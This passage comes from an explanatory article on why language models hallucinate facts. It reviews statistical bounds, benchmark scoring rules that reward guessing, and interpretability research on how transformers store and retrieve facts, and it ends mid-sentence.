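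Real models do much worse than that learner. Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned almost nothing about people who appeared about once, so a real model's errors should be well above the floor. Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical need for models to invent academic references, since even an uncited paper is usually listed on its authors' CVs and in several indexes. But in Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 garbled references to papers with dozens of citations. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause, and forgetting between exposures is another. The theorem therefore explains guesses about facts missing from the data, while much of the link between frequency and recall probably comes from imperfect memory.

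### Why the bound does not force a model to answer

Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. This program is consistent with their theorem because its δ is large.

δ is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the source text made up of responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. Suppose a model correctly states the birthday of everyone in its training data and replies "I don't know" about everyone else, while the source text always gives a date. The model is certain of everything it writes, so all its responses are above the threshold and they make up 100% of its output. They make up only 85% of the source text, because the other 15% consists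 of dates the model never gives. δ is therefore 15 percentage points, which cancels the singleton rate and leaves no floor.

Pretraining pushes a model away from saying "I don't know". If the next document gives a stranger's birthday, a model that put all its probability on "I don't know" incurs a large loss, while one that spread its probability over 365 dates incurs a moderate one. Kalai and colleagues show that δ, their measure of miscalibration, equals the slope of the training loss as all the high-probability responses are scaled up or down together. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, and training tends to make that change. OpenAI's measurements fit this account, since GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training. But OpenAI took those measurements on multiple-choice questions, a much easier case than free text.

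Adding "I don't know" to the training data would not solve the problem either, as Kalai and colleagues stress in the 2026 paper. Their proof already allows for documents that decline to answer. A calibrated model learns to decline a question as often as the documents do, and those documents reflect what their writers did not know, which can be quite different from what the model does not know. Teaching a model to recognise its own gaps is a job for post-training. (Chat models do develop internal circuits for declining to answer, which a later section describes.)

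### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 6% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests in 2025 and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for declining, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains an invented detail.

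Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If the test-maker wants answers only from a model that is more than t confident, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for giving it. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the expected score is 4p − 3. This is positive only when p is above 0.75. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds. The 2026 version has 3.)

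| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (obscure player's birth year) | 0.06 | −2.76 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 96% (Kasparov's birth year) | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0 |

Some tests, such as AA-Omniscience, already subtract points for errors. Kalai and colleagues want the mainstream tests to do the same, because developers use those scores to choose between models. They also argue that an unstated penalty is unfair, because a model can't distinguish an exam question from a patient's request for advice.

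For the 2026 paper, researchers tested the effect of stating the scoring rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. They compared each model's plain answers with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated scoring rule, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the rule, all four models scored better with the safeguard at penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. They also improved at a penalty of 0, but there the researchers had replaced the safeguard with a different procedure that picks the better of two answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than if it had declined every question, even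 though it had been told the penalty.

This experiment shows that the choice of scoring rule can decide whether a safeguard looks worthwhile. It doesn't show that right-or-wrong tests caused these models to guess. Showing that would require training similar models under different scoring rules. Right-or-wrong tests do create an incentive to guess, but it is unknown how much of today's guessing that incentive explains.

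### Testing the link between singletons and errors

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the statistical half of the argument on models whose training data they controlled. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training example listed a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. The researchers varied how often films were repeated to control the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false lists in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

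An error rate of 50% at a singleton rate of 100% is consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration and these models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose. The experiment confirms the direction of the relationship, but Miao and Kearns say that its slope varied a good deal with the type of model and data.

They then deliberately miscalibrated models. In the bigram models, counting about 6% of the examples one extra time halved the error rate in some cases. They also fine-tuned four small transformers on 10,000 invented biographies. At a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training made one of them, T5-Small, write roughly 40% fewer false biographies.

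That figure needs two qualifications. First, T5 models use one network to read and another to write, while GPT-2 and most chatbots use a single network for both. In the two GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced errors by only 8–10%, and late repetition increased them. Second, and more important for rare subjects, Miao and Kearns measured these errors when the model wrote freely, and a model that has seen some people many times can avoid mistakes by writing about those people. When the researchers asked T5-Small about particular people, its accuracy stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition, while a model trained without the repetition kept slowly improving. The repetition changed which subjects the model tended to bring up, and that doesn't help a user who asks about an obscure chess player.

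### Confident errors arrive together with knowledge

In the theory, an ideal model with no information about a person spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that a trained model can be much more confident than that. They trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people, adapted from those of Allen-Zhu and Li, and checked it throughout training.

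The model learned in three phases. First, it quickly learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its performance then plateaued while it developed the attention patterns it needed for recall. This plateau lasted longer when there were more people to learn about. Finally, the model began to learn which person had which attributes.

At each stage, the researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. The best it could do for them was to predict from the general statistics, and early in training it did. But shortly after it began learning facts about the people in its training data, its predictions for people outside that data became worse than the general statistics would have given, because it had started to favour particular wrong answers. Once the model has learned to attach definite attributes to names, it seems to do so even for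 names that have none stored.

Zucchet and colleagues saw much the same overconfidence about strangers when they progressively enlarged the population in the training data, so the lack of practice with new names that comes from training on a fixed group probably doesn't explain it. The theorem doesn't rule out this overconfidence, because its δ is an average over all questions. A model can satisfy it while being overconfident about strangers and slightly underconfident elsewhere. On average, the model was still less confident about strangers than about people in its training data, so its probabilities were of some use in predicting its errors.

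Fine-tuning the model on people absent from its original training data destroyed much of its existing knowledge within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. Fine-tuning on people who had been rare in the original data worked better. In a run with 8,000 frequent people and 120,000 rare ones, it raised accuracy on the rare ones from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the sudden loss of existing knowledge.

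### Is calibration really to blame?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to stop base models from making errors. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements not in its training data. When all the training data is true, a model that states falsehoods must be innovating. They prove that the converse, that a model that innovates also states falsehoods, almost always holds whether or not the model is calibrated, as long as true statements are scarce and unseen statements all look equally plausible.

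Their bound is easy to apply. Let K be the largest number of facts the world could contain and U the number of unseen statements. With probability at least 1 − d, for any d between K/U and 1,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(dU))

If there are 365 unseen statements for every possible fact and d is 0.1, at least 97% of the probability that the model gives to new statements falls on false ones. More training data does not weaken this bound if the model keeps producing new statements at the same rate. Calibration is therefore one of several reasons a model produces new statements, and producing them leads to the errors.

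Das and Srivastava's own experiment gives only limited support to this idea. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation closely tracked hallucination. But the judges, one human and four language models, assessed only whether each text was, or could be, a review, so the experiment measured garbled text more than plausible falsehoods.

These proofs depend mainly on their assumption about unseen statements. A model that has learned to add can correctly write a sum that appears nowhere in its training data. Another branch of theory, language generation in the limit, studies learners that see ever more examples from an unknown set of valid strings. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) recounts that, for a very broad class of such problems, a learner can eventually produce new strings forever without another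 mistake. The learner can generalise because the unknown set belongs to a known collection of sets, whereas birthdays have no such structure to generalise from.

### Where real training data depart from the theory

Most real facts are less predictable than sums but more predictable than birthdays. A model that uses clues, such as a village's Polish-looking name, will make fewer errors than the theorem's minimum, but the same clues mislead it about unusual cases. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corpus that mentions brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as brand B's blue ones. A model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. Its mistakes about rare subjects will then be popular answers, repeated with some confidence, rather than random ones.

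Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by training models to prefer the true answer to the wrong ones the models favoured. On PopQA, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-8B rose from 16% to 39% with further training on facts and to 49% with both kinds of training, but fell to 13% with preference training alone. On a second set of questions, based on the public database Wikidata, its accuracy rose from 24% to 31% with further training on facts, to 39% with preference training alone, and to 48% with both. Popular wrong answers therefore seem to be part of the problem, but training against them helped on both sets only when the model was also trained further on facts.

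The Good-Turing estimate is also hard to apply to web text because it assumes independent draws. Websites copy from one another, so a fact that one person wrote once may appear in fifty places. Developers then remove many duplicates, which turns some repeated facts back into singletons. The singleton rate of a real corpus therefore depends partly on how developers cleaned it. Counting singletons also requires recognising the same fact in different words.

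Users also ask different questions from those that web pages answer. The theorem's 15% is for questions weighted by how often they appear in the training text, where Einstein comes up constantly. Someone researching local chess history asks almost entirely about people who are rare or absent there, and a base model that always answers could be wrong about them nearly every time. False statements in the training data also raise the error rate. Most of these departures from the theorem's assumptions push errors above the lower bound that Kalai and colleagues derived, with learnable patterns the main exception. Because real models exceed that bound by a wide and varying margin, it can't predict how often a particular model will invent a detail about a particular subject.

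## How does a model look up a fact it knows?

Most of what researchers know about recall comes from facts that the model gets right. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", attention heads in the first layers gather the pieces of the name at its last token. Early MLP layers then add what the model associates with the Colosseum, such as Italy, Rome and ruins, to the vector at that token. Meanwhile, the vector at the final word, "of", comes to encode that a country should follow. In later layers, attention heads at "of" read Italy from the vector at the name's last token.

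There is good evidence for these steps in several small and medium-sized models. It is much less clear which weights store the fact and how the MLP layers retrieve it.

### The last token of the name

A model may receive "Colosseum" as several tokens, such as "Col", "os" and "seum". "Col" could also begin "Colombia" or "Colorado". Each position in a transformer can use only itself and earlier positions, so the whole name first becomes available at its last token.

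*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gave the first strong evidence that this position matters. Its method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the network three times on the same prompt. In the first run, the researchers leave the prompt unchanged and save every internal vector. In the second, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, which obscures what the sentence is about. In the third, they add the noise again but restore one saved vector, at one position and one layer. If the right answer recovers, that vector carried information the model needed to produce it. In one example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the probability the model assigned to "Seattle" as the Space Needle's location from 0.923 to 0.001.

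Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, could complete. On average, the noise reduced the probability of the right word from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at the name's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the roughly 18.6 percentage points lost. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also worked, as expected, since the model's prediction comes from there.

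The researchers then restored only the outputs of the MLP layers, or only those of the attention layers, ten layers at a time. At the name's last token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. Restoring a single MLP layer's output had almost no effect, so the information seems to build up over several layers. They also restored an early vector at the name while holding the MLP layers at that token to their noisy outputs. The early vector no longer helped, so a clean name is of little use until the middle MLP layers have processed it.

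At the name, attention seems mainly to combine the tokens. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, the earliest attention layers had a strong effect at the name's last token. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, suggests that the model recognises the name as a unit there, and reports little sign that attention recalls facts about it.

The decisive token sometimes comes before the last one. For Windows Media Player, the model looked up the manufacturer at "Windows", and for Mitsubishi Electric, the location of the headquarters did not depend on "Electric". In both cases, the first word identifies the company.

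### Early layers add what the model associates with the name

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined what the vector at the name's last token contains. They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. When they applied the logit lens to the vector for Iron Man, the high-scoring words included Marvel, Avenger, suit and Stark.

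To measure this, the researchers took the 50 highest-scoring words for each vector and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, ignoring common words. In the upper layers, the share was close to 50%. For the average of the name's input vectors, before any layer had acted on them, it was 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J. This increase in related words is called subject enrichment. When they set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP layers to zero at the name's last token, starting early in the network, the share in GPT-2 XL fell by about 88%. Removing attention outputs in the same way reduced it by less than 30%.

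The measure is lenient because it counts any word that appears in passages about the subject. Enrichment adds associations, only some of which are facts. For example, the vector for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, was associated with Indonesia and Jakarta but also with Thailand and Bangkok.

In the Colosseum prompt, these associations can't depend on the question, because the name comes before "is in the country of". The vector at the name would be the same if the rest of the prompt were about when the building was finished.

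Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, repeated this kind of analysis on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with 2,000 prompts for each. They froze the vectors at the name by copying them from one layer into all later ones, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. On average, this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. But in most of their prompts the relation came before the name, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", so the early layers may have been looking up only the attribute that the prompt asked for. Llama needed more layers when the name came first, but there were few such prompts.

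The researchers also searched for a set of layers that produced the answer but failed if any one layer was removed. They fed vectors from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates instead of Merkel, into the layers outside the set. The average set had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the input vector as one. In a third of cases in Llama and more than three-quarters in Qwen, the set skipped at least one layer in between. For over 80% of the facts, the researchers found a second set, usually deeper in the network, that also produced the right answer. Nobody knows whether the models use these backup routes in normal operation.

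### Where is the fact stored?

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers store the facts. To test this, they changed the weights of a single MLP layer so that, for example, GPT-2 XL would place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

This result doesn't establish that the edited layer stores the fact. A successful edit shows that the layer can override the old answer, but that answer may have come from somewhere else. Hase and colleagues later showed that editing can also succeed at layers where causal tracing does not locate the fact. Hochman and colleagues call the idea that each fact sits in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They suggest that an edit works when it changes a step that the computation has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there.

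How the MLP layers turn a name into an attribute is also largely unexplained. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a project by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried to explain this for one narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. The team reduced the relevant part of a pretrained model to five MLP layers. These layers take the sum of the vectors for a name's tokens and output a vector from which a simple linear rule can extract the sport. This reduced model was right 86% of the time on a filtered set of athletes.

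The five layers act as a lookup table. They have to respond to combinations of tokens, since neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone is enough to identify a basketball player. The team wanted to know how individual neurons implement the table. It ruled out some simple explanations, but by its own account it mostly failed.

There may be no simple explanation of how the lookup works. Nanda and colleagues argue that factual recall, in its ideal form, is pure memorisation, so researchers can't expect to find a rule in the weights that connects athletes' names to their sports. At most there are rules of thumb, such as guessing from a name's likely country of origin. We know roughly where in the network the lookup happens, but we can't read the stored facts from the weights.

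### Later attention heads extract the attribute

The Colosseum's vector now contains Italy, among many other attributes. To find out how the right attribute reaches the end of the prompt, Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to other positions, a few layers at a time. The probability of the right answer fell by 35–45% when they blocked attention to the words outside the name, and by up to 60% when they blocked attention to the name itself, with the latter effect peaking in later layers. So information about the relation, which the other words express, reaches the last position before information about the subject. This was true whether the name or the relation came first in the sentence.

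They then applied the logit lens to the vector that each attention layer adds at the last position. In 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 XL had the final answer as its top word. When they blocked attention to the name, this fell to 30.2%. The heads did more than copy the name's vector, in which the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among some 50,000 tokens. The attention layer moved that attribute to first place, a step called attribute extraction.

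To test whether extraction depends on enrichment, Geva and colleagues gave the later attention layers the name's vectors from early in the network, before the MLP layers had added much. Extraction fell by up to 50%, which is the best evidence that it does. Doing the same to the other words had a weaker effect, which suggests that the relation needs little processing before the heads can use it.

Part of the fact may be stored in the attention heads themselves. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% of those in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head directly linked one of the name's tokens to the attribute. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread across 150 heads.

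In almost a third of the prompts, no attention layer had the answer as its top word, although the model answered them all correctly. MLP layers account for some of these cases. Another likely reason is that several components can together favour the right answer even if none ranks it first.

### The answer is a sum of scores

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found that recall mostly works by this kind of addition. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can apply the unembedding to each head's output separately, apart from a rescaling step, and see how many points that head added to Italy's score. They can also divide those points by whether the information came from the name or from the relation's words.

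Chughtai and colleagues did this for 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They sorted the important heads into three types:

- Subject heads attend mostly to the name and extract attributes of the subject, even irrelevant ones. One of them still favours basketball when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads attend mostly to the relation's words and raise many answers of the right type, such as countries, by about the same amounts for every subject.
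- Mixed heads attend to both and do both jobs.

The MLP layers at the last position act much like relation heads, raising the scores of many countries without singling out the right one. Across all the prompts, subject heads contributed 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the score. The boundaries between the types of head are also somewhat arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge. A head counts as a subject head, for example, if the name accounts for more than ten times as much of its contribution as the relation does.

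The model's ranking of possible answers shows signs of the addition. For the Colosseum prompt, it ranked Italy first, Albania second and Rome third. Italy gets points both for being a country and for its connection to the Colosseum, while Albania gets them only for being a country and Rome only for its close connection to the Colosseum.

The numbers below are made up to show how this works. The probabilities assume that Italy, France and Rome are the only possible answers.

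| Source of the score | Italy | France | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Mixed heads, from the name | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mixed heads, from the relation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| MLP layers | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10.5** | **5.8** | **4.5** |
| Probability | 98.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| **Total without the two rows from the name** | **5.5** | **5.8** | **0** |
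| Probability | 42.5% | 57.3% | 0.2% |

In the first sum, the subject heads score Italy and Rome about equally, and the relation heads score France slightly highest. Italy still has the highest total by 4.7 points, which the softmax converts to a probability close to 1.

Suppose the prompt instead names a small amphitheatre that the model has learned nothing about. The subject heads, and the part of the mixed heads' output that depends on the name, contribute almost nothing, while the other rows stay the same. Rome is ruled out because it is not a country, and France scores slightly higher than the other countries for reasons unrelated to the amphitheatre. If the table included every country, the probability would be spread over dozens of them, much as it was over birth years for the obscure chess player. The model would still answer with a country, but it would have no information about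 which one was correct.

This second sum is an inference from the mechanism. Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten, so they did not test the inference on subjects about which the model had learned nothing. Two of Meng and colleagues' results fit it. When they added noise to the name, GPT-2 XL still gave the right word an average probability of 8.5%, although the noise may not have hidden the name completely. In another example, the model's prediction of which instrument a person played was uncertain, and no MLP layers at the name had a decisive effect. The model seems to have predicted the piano because the prompt contained the word "performing".

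Real unfamiliar names rarely contribute exactly zero. A Polish-looking name adds points for Poland, and the model that Zucchet and colleagues trained favoured particular wrong answers for people it had never seen. (The next section follows actual errors through these steps, and a later one describes how recognising a name affects the extraction heads.)

Real heads are also less tidy than the table. One mixed head in Pythia-2.8B gave Italy 0.96 points from the name "Colosseum" and 0.30 from the relation's words, and it gave Rome 0.72 and 0.22 respectively. The relation's words favour Italian answers here probably because earlier layers have copied some information about the Colosseum to them.

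To test whether each type of component matters, the researchers removed the direct contribution of one type at a time. Before any removal, the average loss on the seven prompts about countries corresponds to a typical probability of about 60% for the right answer. This fell to about 21% without the MLP layers, 17% without the subject heads, 9% without the mixed heads and under 2% without the relation heads. The relation heads mattered most in this small sample, even though they don't identify the right country. Without them, words such as Rome and Italian can take probability from Italy.

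Chughtai and colleagues speculate that combining several simple, shallow circuits is easier for networks than building a single precise circuit. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows that, in theory, even a one-layer network without an MLP can recall facts using one head for the relation and one for the subject. In trained models, how the work is divided among heads varies. According to *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), the range of answers a relation allows predicts how concentrated that relation's specific signals are in single heads.

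The mechanism works in one direction, from the name to the attribute. This may help explain why a model trained on "A is B" often fails to produce A when asked about B. Training on "A is B" strengthens the lookup from A to B, which the model can't use to retrieve A from B. Chughtai and colleagues describe their evidence for this explanation as indirect.

### When one matrix can do the lookup

For some relations, the whole computation from the enriched name to the answer is close to a single matrix multiplication. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated it by

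o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the vector at the name's last token in a middle layer and o is the final vector at the end of the prompt. The matrix W and the vector b belong to the relation and are the same for every subject. To estimate W for "has the capital city of", researchers take a few countries, calculate how a small change in s would alter o for each, and average the results. They can then apply W and b to a country they left out and see whether the model's answer comes out.

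This linear relation decoding works well for most relations, including a country's largest city. But no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched GPT-J on more than 6% of company chief executives, even though the model could name 69 correctly. The model must use a more complicated computation for those facts.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that the difference between relations is closely linked to training frequency. They studied 24 relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose training data are public, and counted how often each relation's subjects and attributes appeared together. They then used the matrix in reverse to edit subjects' vectors, for example changing the vector for Miles Davis so that the model said he played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of edits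 that succeed is the relation's causality score, and they treated relations scoring above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

Relations reached that level, on average, once their subjects and attributes had appeared together about this often:

| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

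The thresholds hardly depended on the stage of training. If a relation reached the required count early, it usually had a good linear approximation by then. In the OLMo models, the causality score correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and attribute appeared together, but only at 0.66 with the subject's own frequency and 0.59 with the attribute's. Kandpal and colleagues similarly found that the joint count mattered more for recall than the subject's fame did.

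The counts in the table are averages over a whole relation and concern linear decoding rather than recall, so they don't show how many documents a model needs to learn a fact. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training data, and only 44% of the edits worked. Yet the model named the right constellation for 84% of the stars when the prompt included five examples. Merullo and colleagues also note that they did not vary the frequencies, so they can't say that frequency causes the linear structure. Testing that would require training the same model again on altered data.

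If frequency is the cause, common facts might make rare ones easier to recall. All the subjects in a relation share one matrix, so a model that has learned the matrix from famous musicians could apply it to an obscure one, if the obscure musician's vector contains the instrument. Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding varied biographies of celebrities improved recall of facts about other people, but nobody has shown that a shared matrix was the reason.

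### Stored pairs or structured vectors?

The usual picture of an MLP layer is a memory of key-value pairs, in which the vector for the Colosseum is a key and the Colosseum's properties are the value. In this picture, the facts are in the MLP weights, and storing twice as many facts takes about twice as many weights.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe an alternative in which the facts are in the subject's own vector. In the simplest version, this vector is a row of blocks, one for each relation:

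s = (country, city, architect, …)

The MLP then only has to pick the block for the requested fact, and it can use the same procedure for every subject. The researchers prove that a one-layer transformer can recall R facts about each of N subjects this way, using vectors of length 6R log N + 1. The length grows slowly with the number of subjects because it takes only about log N numbers to tell N possible answers apart. Every subject still needs its own vector, so the total number of parameters is similar to that in the key-value picture, but the MLP can be much smaller.

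Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether training produces such a solution by training one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, the models memorised every fact once their vectors had 128 entries. When the researchers fixed the subject vectors at random values, so that only the other weights could store facts, the models needed 512 entries per vector.

A further test separates the two pictures more directly. The researchers froze a trained network, invented a completely new set of facts and calculated subject vectors that would encode them. Without any further training, the frozen MLP got many of the new facts right. A table of the old facts could not have done this. (When the vectors were too short for all the facts, the models mostly answered with another attribute of the same subject.)

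Ordinary language models differ from this set-up because they have input vectors for tokens, not for buildings. They have no ready-made vector for the Colosseum and must construct one from "Col", "os" and "seum". The experiments on enrichment suggest that early MLP layers do much of this construction. Both pictures could therefore be partly right, since a lookup in the early layers could build a structured vector and a simpler selection could follow. Ravfogel and colleagues allow for this possibility.

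They also looked for such structure in five pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to predict the attribute from the vector at the name's last token. On an independent set of facts that the models knew, the probes' first choice was right 53–55% of the time at the best layer, compared with 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer.

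The probes worked best about 50–80% of the way through the network, but Hochman and colleagues found that the name's vector was usually good enough much earlier. The attention heads may be able to use an attribute before it is in a form these probes can detect. The probe results are only correlations, and the causal tests of the geometric picture come from the small one-layer models.

### How far researchers have checked larger models

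The evidence for this account comes mainly from GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-2.8B, which are tiny by current standards. Meng and colleagues repeated causal tracing on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, and again found that the MLP layers had a strong effect at the name's last token, though attention in the first layers mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. GPT-NeoX is the largest model in which any of these studies intervened to test recall. None of them examined the internals of a frontier commercial model.

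The prompts were also narrow, and most called for a one-word or even one-token answer that the model could give immediately. Current chatbots often write out intermediate steps, which could change how they retrieve a fact. For questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of X?", Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer network can answer by looking up one fact at a time if it writes down each intermediate name. A network that has to answer at once needs either a much wider MLP or much longer vectors.

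Some details change in slightly larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, relation heads raise the scores of all sports in the same way for every athlete. In Pythia-6.9B, one of them raises basketball more for Michael Jordan and soccer more for David Beckham, even though it attends only to the relation's words. Chughtai and colleagues found that earlier heads had copied information about the athlete to the word "sport". When they blocked that transfer, the head's effect was again the same for every athlete. They expect larger models to use even more sophisticated circuits.

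## When recall fails, is the fact missing or out of reach?

The Scottish band Love and Money formed in 1985 with Bobby Paterson on bass. If a model names a different bassist, training may have left no usable trace of Paterson's role in its weights, or the model may have stored the fact and failed to retrieve it. The wrong answer looks the same either way. Fixing a missing fact takes more training or an outside source, but the model may be able to retrieve a stored fact if the question is reworded or it has time to think.

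Sometimes the fact is missing, and sometimes the model has stored it but fails to retrieve it. Models with a few billion parameters seem to lack many of the facts they get wrong. The strongest commercial models have stored nearly all the facts in a recent test drawn from Wikipedia, and most of their mistakes on it come from failing to retrieve them. This result can't be assumed to hold for much rarer facts, which may appear in one document or none.

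### Failed enrichment and failed extraction

As the previous section explained, early MLP layers enrich the vector at the end of the subject's name, and later attention heads extract the requested attribute from it. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which step had failed when a model answered incorrectly. They tested three models, each with 6 to 7 billion parameters, on fill-in prompts such as "The capital city of France is".

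For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to the output of every MLP layer at the last token of the name and recorded the best rank the true answer reached. If the true answer never ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary, they classed the error as an enrichment failure. If it did, they assumed enrichment had worked and classed the error as an extraction failure.

| Model | Correct answers | Errors from failed enrichment | Errors from failed extraction |
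|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 50% | 22% | 78% |
| Pythia | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-J | 27% | 67% | 33% |

The top 1% contains 320 tokens in Llama-2 and 502 in the other two models. When a model answered correctly, the true answer almost always reached the top 1% in at least one layer.

The researchers then checked the division with activation patching. They added random noise to the name's input vectors and kept only the noise that made the model rank the true answer above its original wrong one. They then put vectors from the original run back into the noisy run, one at a time, to see which restored the error. The largest effects came from the outputs of early MLP layers at the name for enrichment failures, and from the outputs of late attention layers at the end of the prompt for extraction failures.

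So the two groups of errors differ inside the network. But random noise contains no information about where a building is, so some of the switches to the true answer must have been luck. In the made-up example of the unknown amphitheatre, France led Italy by only 0.3 points, a lead that a small disturbance could reverse. Still, noise favoured the true answer much more often in extraction failures (55% of attempts) than in enrichment failures (14%), which suggests that the model was closer to the right answer in extraction failures.

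The groups also differed in how strongly the model associated the subject with each answer. Yu and colleagues measured this by the inner product of the subject's and the answer's input vectors, which is larger when the two point in similar directions. In enrichment failures, it averaged 0.47 for the true answer and 0.81 for the wrong one. In extraction failures, the averages were 1.17 and 1.69. The wrong answer had the stronger association in both groups, but the subjects of enrichment failures had weak associations with everything, as one would expect of obscure subjects. (Yu and colleagues write that the models were less certain in enrichment failures, but their own averages point slightly the other way.)

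The 1% threshold makes it hard to say how many of these errors were failures to extract a stored fact. A random token has a 1% chance of being in the top 1% at any given layer, but the researchers took the best rank over 28 or 32 layers. If the layers were independent, a random token would pass about a quarter of the time. They aren't, so the rate is probably lower. But most of the true answers weren't random tokens. The top 320 tokens can include dozens of countries or languages, so a model that only vaguely associates a village's name with Europe could rank Poland, Germany and France in the top 1% without having stored which country the village is in.

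Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens is less reliable in early layers, so the threshold can also make a stored fact look missing. They suggest that GPT-J has so many enrichment failures because it has less general knowledge than the other models. Yet GPT-J answered slightly more questions correctly than Pythia, so the lens may just work less well on GPT-J.

### Right answers that the model does not give

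It is better to compare the true answer with other answers of the same kind. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) did this in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, using 500 PopQA questions per model. Their main results cover eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They checked only the first token of each answer, and by that measure each model got between 358 and 426 of the questions wrong.

The researchers examined the residual stream at the end of the prompt, between 40% and 90% of the way through the network. They called the right answer readable if its highest score there beat the highest scores of up to eight other answers from the same relation. For a question about a birthplace, for example, Florence would have to beat eight other cities. They obtained these scores in three ways, with the following results for the questions each model got wrong:

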